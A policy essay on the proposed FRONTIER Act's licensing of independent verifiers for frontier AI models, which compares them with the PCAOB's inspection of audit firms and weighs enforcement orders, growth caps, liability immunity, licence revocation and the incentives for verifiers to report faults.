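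A public official should decide which recommendations become orders. The developer would first publish, alongside the IVO's opinion, its plan for carrying out each recommendation or its reasons for refusing. If an important fault remained after the deadline, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment from a different IVO, which the bill already allows. If that assessment confirmed the fault, the Under Secretary could order the developer to correct it by a fixed date. The developer should be free to achieve the same result by other means and to have an independent judge review the order. A fine for disobeying the order should be a share of revenue, so that it affects the largest developer as much as the smallest.

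Regulators can also cap a company's growth, a penalty harsher than a fine but milder than a shutdown. American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo $185 million in 2016 after its employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had repaired its management and controls and outsiders had reviewed the repairs. The bank stayed open and customers kept their accounts, but it could not expand with its rivals. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025.

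The Under Secretary could similarly forbid a developer to start a larger training run, or to give its internal models new permissions, until a fresh sample showed that staff were reading the alerts. Existing customers would lose nothing, so officials would find it easier to carry out this threat than to order a shutdown. The cap would hurt the developer mainly in its race with competitors, where it is most sensitive. But a developer that took seven years over its repairs, as Wells Fargo did, would fall too far behind to catch up, and a cap imposed by mistake could ruin it. The Under Secretary would therefore need to set a precise test for lifting the cap and check within days whether the developer had passed.

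None of these steps should delay an emergency order when the danger is immediate. For those cases, Congress could borrow from the prisons inspectorate and require the Secretary to answer every IVO referral in writing within, say, three days. The Secretary could still decide not to act, but would have to sign the answer and give reasons for either decision. The answer should go to Congress at once, though it could be kept from the public at first if publishing it would help an attacker.

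## Holding the inspecting bodies to account

People who rely on an inspection report have to trust the body that wrote it, because few of them can check its work. If an inspecting body wrongly passes a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to complain, and outsiders may not notice the error until the model does harm. If it wrongly fails a safe model, the developer will object, but readers may discount the objection because they assume any company would object to failing.

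Take an invented verifier whose only two biologists resigned in the spring. It has to report on a developer's new model in June, so a junior colleague reruns last year's questions about viruses and finds no dangerous ability. Four kinds of check might deal with this:

- Licence review: an official compares the verifier's staff with the list it supplied when it applied for its licence, and sees that the biologists have gone.
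- Repeat inspection: another team tests the same model, or reads the verifier's files, and discovers that the questions were too easy.
- Liability: people whom the model harmed sue the verifier, and a court makes it hand over its records and perhaps pay.
- Reporting to a legislature: an independent office tells lawmakers that the country's verifiers have too few biologists, or that the official in charge hasn't ordered a repeat inspection for two years.

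Licence review can miss a well-staffed verifier that does lazy work. Repeat inspections check only the reports that someone selects, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. Lawmakers seldom look at individual reports, but they can also check the officials who oversee the verifiers.

### How the United States inspects its auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte examined Arthur Andersen's quality controls and approved them in a report that Andersen released in January 2002, a month after its client Enron went bankrupt. Later that year Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

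The PCAOB also sets auditing standards and can discipline audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. Most of that budget comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, according to the SEC (2026), so the audit firms do not pay their own inspectors.

PCAOB staff inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They pick some of a firm's finished audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. A "Part I.A" deficiency, the most serious kind of finding about an audit, means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its latest report on Deloitte.

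An AI inspectorate could review verifiers' files in the same way. The official would ask how many questions the invented verifier put to the model, who wrote them and how hard anyone tried to get past the model's refusals. This would take less time than repeating the tests and would work even if the developer had since replaced the model. But a file review cannot find faults that don't show in the file, so the inspectorate would also need to repeat some tests.

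An audit firm has 30 days to challenge the findings in a draft report, and the PCAOB may change them. Once the report is final, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it before publication. The SEC can decline, but if it agrees, it is supposed to overturn a finding only if the PCAOB acted arbitrarily. These exchanges are not made public.

The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality-control system private for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time. In March 2026 it published more of an earlier report because a firm had missed that deadline. The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but clients may rely on a badly run auditor for a year without knowing it. Under the FRONTIER Act's six-month cycle, an AI verifier could issue two reports in those 12 months, so three months would be a better limit,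 and the government should know about the problem from the start.

### Have the inspections improved audits?

The "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the value of the American stock market. PCAOB inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26 percent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025 (Flook (2026), *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent in 2025. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB found problems in 39 percent of audits in 2024, down from nearly half in 2023 (Bloomberg Law (2025), *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*).

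These rates don't measure the quality of audits in general, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. A falling rate could mean that audits are getting better, or that inspectors are picking easier ones or becoming more lenient.

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that it was lenient with the Big Four (*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Their deficiency rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in 2025, and he calculates that it would have been about 17 percent if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at one in 14,000. All four reports carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB's members to remove findings that its staff had proposed.

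He admits this is speculation about a secret process. Flook notes that preliminary findings had pointed to an improvement in 2025 before most of the present members took office, so later editing probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The profession's own association credits the firms with fixing problems that earlier inspections had found (Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026)). Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the law keeps the drafts confidential.

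Better evidence comes from comparing auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Some countries refused to let its inspectors in, even though local firms audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, and none of these measures directly tests whether an audit was right. But the measures don't depend on the PCAOB's opinion of its own success, and the results suggest that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

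### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described his agency's oversight as a check on "potentially excessive burdens".

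The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, according to the SEC (2026). Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 28 to 5 percent in 2025, the steepest drop among the Big Four. Kramer offers no evidence that anyone acted improperly, but he wants to know whether former Ernst & Young staff at the PCAOB and the SEC stayed out of decisions about the firm.

Logothetis wants inspectors to focus more on firms' quality-control systems. He argues that systems produce good audits, that inspectors will still read individual files, and that reports will not become less transparent (Accounting Today, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*). The SEC approved an amended quality-control standard on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). Studying a firm's system may reveal why the same mistake recurs. But the invented verifier may well have had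 a written rule that a biologist must design its virus tests, and inspectors would discover that nobody followed it only by reading the verifier's files.

The PCAOB's members serve fixed terms, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2010 the SEC has been able to remove them at will. A fixed term for the head of an AI inspectorate might therefore give less protection than it seems to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary who would oversee the IVOs would not even have a fixed term.

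### When an IVO would lose its licence

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Under Secretary to write rules listing the findings that require an IVO's licence to be revoked. These findings would include that the IVO's licence plan was misleading, that it seriously failed to follow the plan, that it has lost its independence from the industry, and that its methods are obsolete.

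An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, even if nobody had been hurt. This ground for revocation matters most for incentives. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the safeguards failed because the developer did not carry out that remedy, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

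| What the IVO did | What the developer did | What happens to the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the fault | Nothing | Lost, even if a careful IVO could not have found the fault |
| Reported it, but recommended too weak a remedy | Carried out the remedy | Lost |
| Reported it and recommended an adequate remedy | Refused | Kept |

An IVO can protect itself by reporting everything that might conceivably go wrong, since it could lose its licence over an omission and an extra paragraph does it little harm. Nobody has licensed an IVO yet, so this is a prediction from the bill's text, but something similar has happened in banking. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering and can be fined for missing one. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, used a mathematical model to show that very large fines make banks also report transactions that are less suspicious, until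 investigators learn less from the reports than they would from a shorter list. He found evidence from the United States consistent with this.

Suppose a developer can fix ten faults before the next assessment. If the IVO lists 12, three of them serious, the developer can fix all three. If the IVO lists 120 without ranking them, and the developer picks ten at random, each serious fault has only about an 8 percent chance of being fixed. A developer that wanted to avoid expensive repairs could fix the ten cheapest faults and report progress.

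An IVO would also be less likely to lose its licence if it recommended a remedy that was certain to work, such as withdrawing the model, even where a better filter would probably be enough. If the developer refused, the IVO would still keep its licence. The July bill has no clear penalty for refusing a recommendation, so the developer would keep its model too, and the fault would remain. The fault would be less likely to remain under the revisions Trahan outlined in November, which would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026)).

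Other pressures would keep the lists shorter. The lead assessor must certify that the report is accurate, and a developer will not want to pay for 120 complaints. The Under Secretary's rules could also require IVOs to rank faults by severity. If an IVO ranked a serious fault as trivial, the rules could treat the fault as missed. An IVO that followed an approved method but missed an unforeseeable fault should get a chance to improve the method before losing its licence.

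### Immunity from lawsuits

Under the bill, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's "willful misconduct" had caused death or serious physical injury. In that case, only the injured, or representatives of the injured or dead, could sue. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowing it had no justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly probable.

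The hypothetical verifier that reused old questions was careless, but would almost certainly be immune. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's documents before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. If a model destroyed $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied on purpose. Prosecutors could still charge someone who knowingly lied to the government, and a developer could probably still sue an IVO that leaked its secrets.

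Immunity would allow small organisations to do this work. Suppose a verifier earns $4 million a year from a client whose model has a one in 2,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. If courts held the verifier responsible for all of it, the expected cost would be $2.5 million a year, well over half the fee. An insurer would charge more than that, if it offered cover at all. Without immunity, the only bidders might be large accountancy firms and organisations with few assets to lose.

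The immunity weakens deterrence less than one might expect. Without it, an uninsured verifier worth $40 million could lose at most that much. If the chance of that loss were one in 2,000 each year, the expected loss would be $20,000 a year, which is barely enough to pay for one more day of testing by a good team.

The people harmed would lose more. They could still sue the developer, but if it went bankrupt they would have nobody else to sue. Lawsuits also uncover documents, and everyone who relied on the same verifier might learn from the files of one careless assessment. The immunity goes further than the federal government's own. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine pursue a claim that officials had approved the vaccine in breach of mandatory rules. The family did not have to show that the officials meant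 any harm.

Congress could allow claims against verifiers for gross negligence but cap damages at, say, two years of the client's fees. The verifier in the example would risk $8 million, which an insurer could cover, and a court could examine its records. Capped damages would not compensate the victims of a large catastrophe, so compulsory insurance or a public fund would have to.

### When does it pay to report a fault?

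With most lawsuits ruled out, a verifier that depends on fees has to weigh its client against its licence. If it cares only about money, it gains by reporting a serious fault when:

chance of exposure × value of the licence > business lost by reporting

In the invented example from the discussion of independence, reporting the fault would cost the verifier $4 million in business, and its licence was worth $40 million. Reporting is the better financial choice only if the chance of exposure is above 10 percent, where exposure means that officials learn of the unreported fault and revoke the licence.

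Without repeat inspections, exposure would depend mostly on an accident, a leak or an employee who speaks up. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill would let any member of the public report an incident in confidence but leaves out the whistleblower protections that were in the sponsors' earlier draft. Restoring them would be an easy way to make exposure more likely.

Now suppose this chance is 2 percent, the Under Secretary randomly selects a quarter of assessments to be repeated, and a repeat has a 60 percent chance of finding a fault that the verifier hid. The chance that the fault stays hidden is then 0.98 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.6), or about 83 percent, which leaves about a 17 percent chance of exposure.

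| Share of assessments repeated | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $0.8 million | Silence |
| 10% | 8% | $3.2 million | Silence |
| 25% | 17% | $6.7 million | Reporting |
| 50% | 31% | $12.6 million | Reporting |

The change comes at about 14 percent, or one assessment in seven. That seems affordable, but in the example one client accounts for only a tenth of what the licence is worth. If a verifier has a few equal clients and its licence is worth only their business, the chance of exposure has to exceed one divided by the number of clients. With three clients it must exceed 33 percent, so the Under Secretary would have to repeat more than half of all assessments. With two clients, the Under Secretary would have to repeat about four in five. A verifier with only one client does better by staying silent however many assessments are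 repeated, because losing that client already removes all the licence's value.

Real verifiers also care about their reputation and the truth, and a developer might keep one that reports faults. But only about five companies would have to hire an IVO, so IVOs would commonly have only one or two clients. If an authority assigned the verifiers, they would lose little or no business by reporting a fault, and even a small chance of being caught hiding one would make honesty more profitable. Repeat inspection would then be needed mainly to catch careless work.

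#### Who should repeat the work?

The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments but sets no minimum number, so a future Under Secretary could order none. It also doesn't specify who would choose the IVO when a developer has to obtain an extra assessment. The PCAOB, by contrast, must inspect the largest audit firms every year, and it uses its own staff.

Having rival IVOs repeat tests would bring back some of the problems of the system before 2002. An IVO that hoped to win the client might exaggerate its rival's mistakes. If three IVOs regularly checked one another, each would also have a reason to be lenient with the others. Government staff could avoid both problems by reading the files themselves and hiring outside specialists for the tests that need repeating.

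The verifier must not know in advance which assessments officials will repeat. Former PCAOB employees at KPMG helped the firm get confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff revised some of the files. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and cheating in training exams. An AI inspectorate could choose assessments by lottery after the verifier submits its report and a sealed copy of its files.

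Publishing the results would help honest clients. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the directors who oversee companies' audits told the PCAOB in 2025 interviews that trends in deficiency rates were useful for comparing audit firms. But a developer could use the same figures to find a lenient verifier, which is another reason not to let developers choose their verifiers.

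### Revoking one licence out of three

A verifier will fear losing its licence only if it believes officials would revoke it. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies, which left four big audit firms instead of five. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, almost nothing remained of the firm. When KPMG admitted that year to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges in return for $456 million and promises of reform. Many observers thought they did so partly because they feared leaving only three big firms.

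The shortage would be worse for frontier AI. Suppose three IVOs serve five developers, and one with two clients loses its licence. The other two IVOs would have to find more virologists and security engineers quickly, and their new teams might need months to learn the developers' systems. Under the bill, developers must retain an IVO within a year after the first suitable IVO gets its licence or 90 days after they first qualify as very large, whichever is later. The bill provides no grace period after a revocation, so if that deadline had passed, on a literal reading both clients would be in breach from the day their IVO lost its licence. If neither remaining IVO had room for them, they could face daily fines for a breach they couldn't correct.

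An Under Secretary who foresaw these consequences might avoid making the finding that required revocation. If a verifier expected only one in four exposed failures to lead to revocation, the chance of discovery in the earlier example would have to be 40 percent, rather than 10 percent, for reporting to be in its interest.

The bill needs penalties for IVOs that are milder than revoking their licenses. Its daily fines apply to developers, and it sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents something material, although it forbids this. The PCAOB can fine firms and bar individuals from auditing. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for widespread cheating in exams and permanently barred one of the firm's former leaders, and the firm stayed open. The Under Secretary's power to make rules on "corrective action or loss of license" might already allow some milder steps, such as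 forbidding an IVO to take new clients or making it replace a team leader.

The government should have a plan for an IVO's clients in case of revocation. It could let the assessment team move to another IVO without the managers responsible for the failure, and appoint a temporary supervisor to finish urgent work. Developers would need a few months to find a replacement. In that time, government staff could at least watch the most dangerous systems. Even a small technical staff at the inspectorate would make the threat of revocation much more believable.

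### An annual report to Congress

The bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report to Congress each year on the market for IVOs, including how many have licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are of the industry. The GAO would also recommend ways to make them more independent. The GAO works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term, so the Commerce Department could not easily soften its conclusions.

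Congress could learn of a shortage from this report before a revocation made it urgent. If the GAO found that three IVOs all relied on the same two virologists, for example, Congress could pay to train more. But the bill does not require the GAO to check whether the IVOs' findings were right, so a market could look healthy on every measure in the report even if all its verifiers had missed the same fault. The Under Secretary also does not have to tell Congress how many assessments officials repeated, how often the second team disagreed, or how many licences came under review.

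The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law. The licensing rules could take six months of that, so there might be hardly any IVOs to study. Later reports should include the number and results of repeat inspections, and any findings officials dropped or softened after an IVO or a developer objected. The GAO could give Congress the details of unfinished cases in confidence.

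Kramer wants Congress to ask the PCAOB about dropped findings. He thought a change of party control might lead to closer questioning, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have since won both chambers. A law requiring a yearly count of dropped findings would let an AI inspectorate's overseers scrutinize them without waiting for an election.
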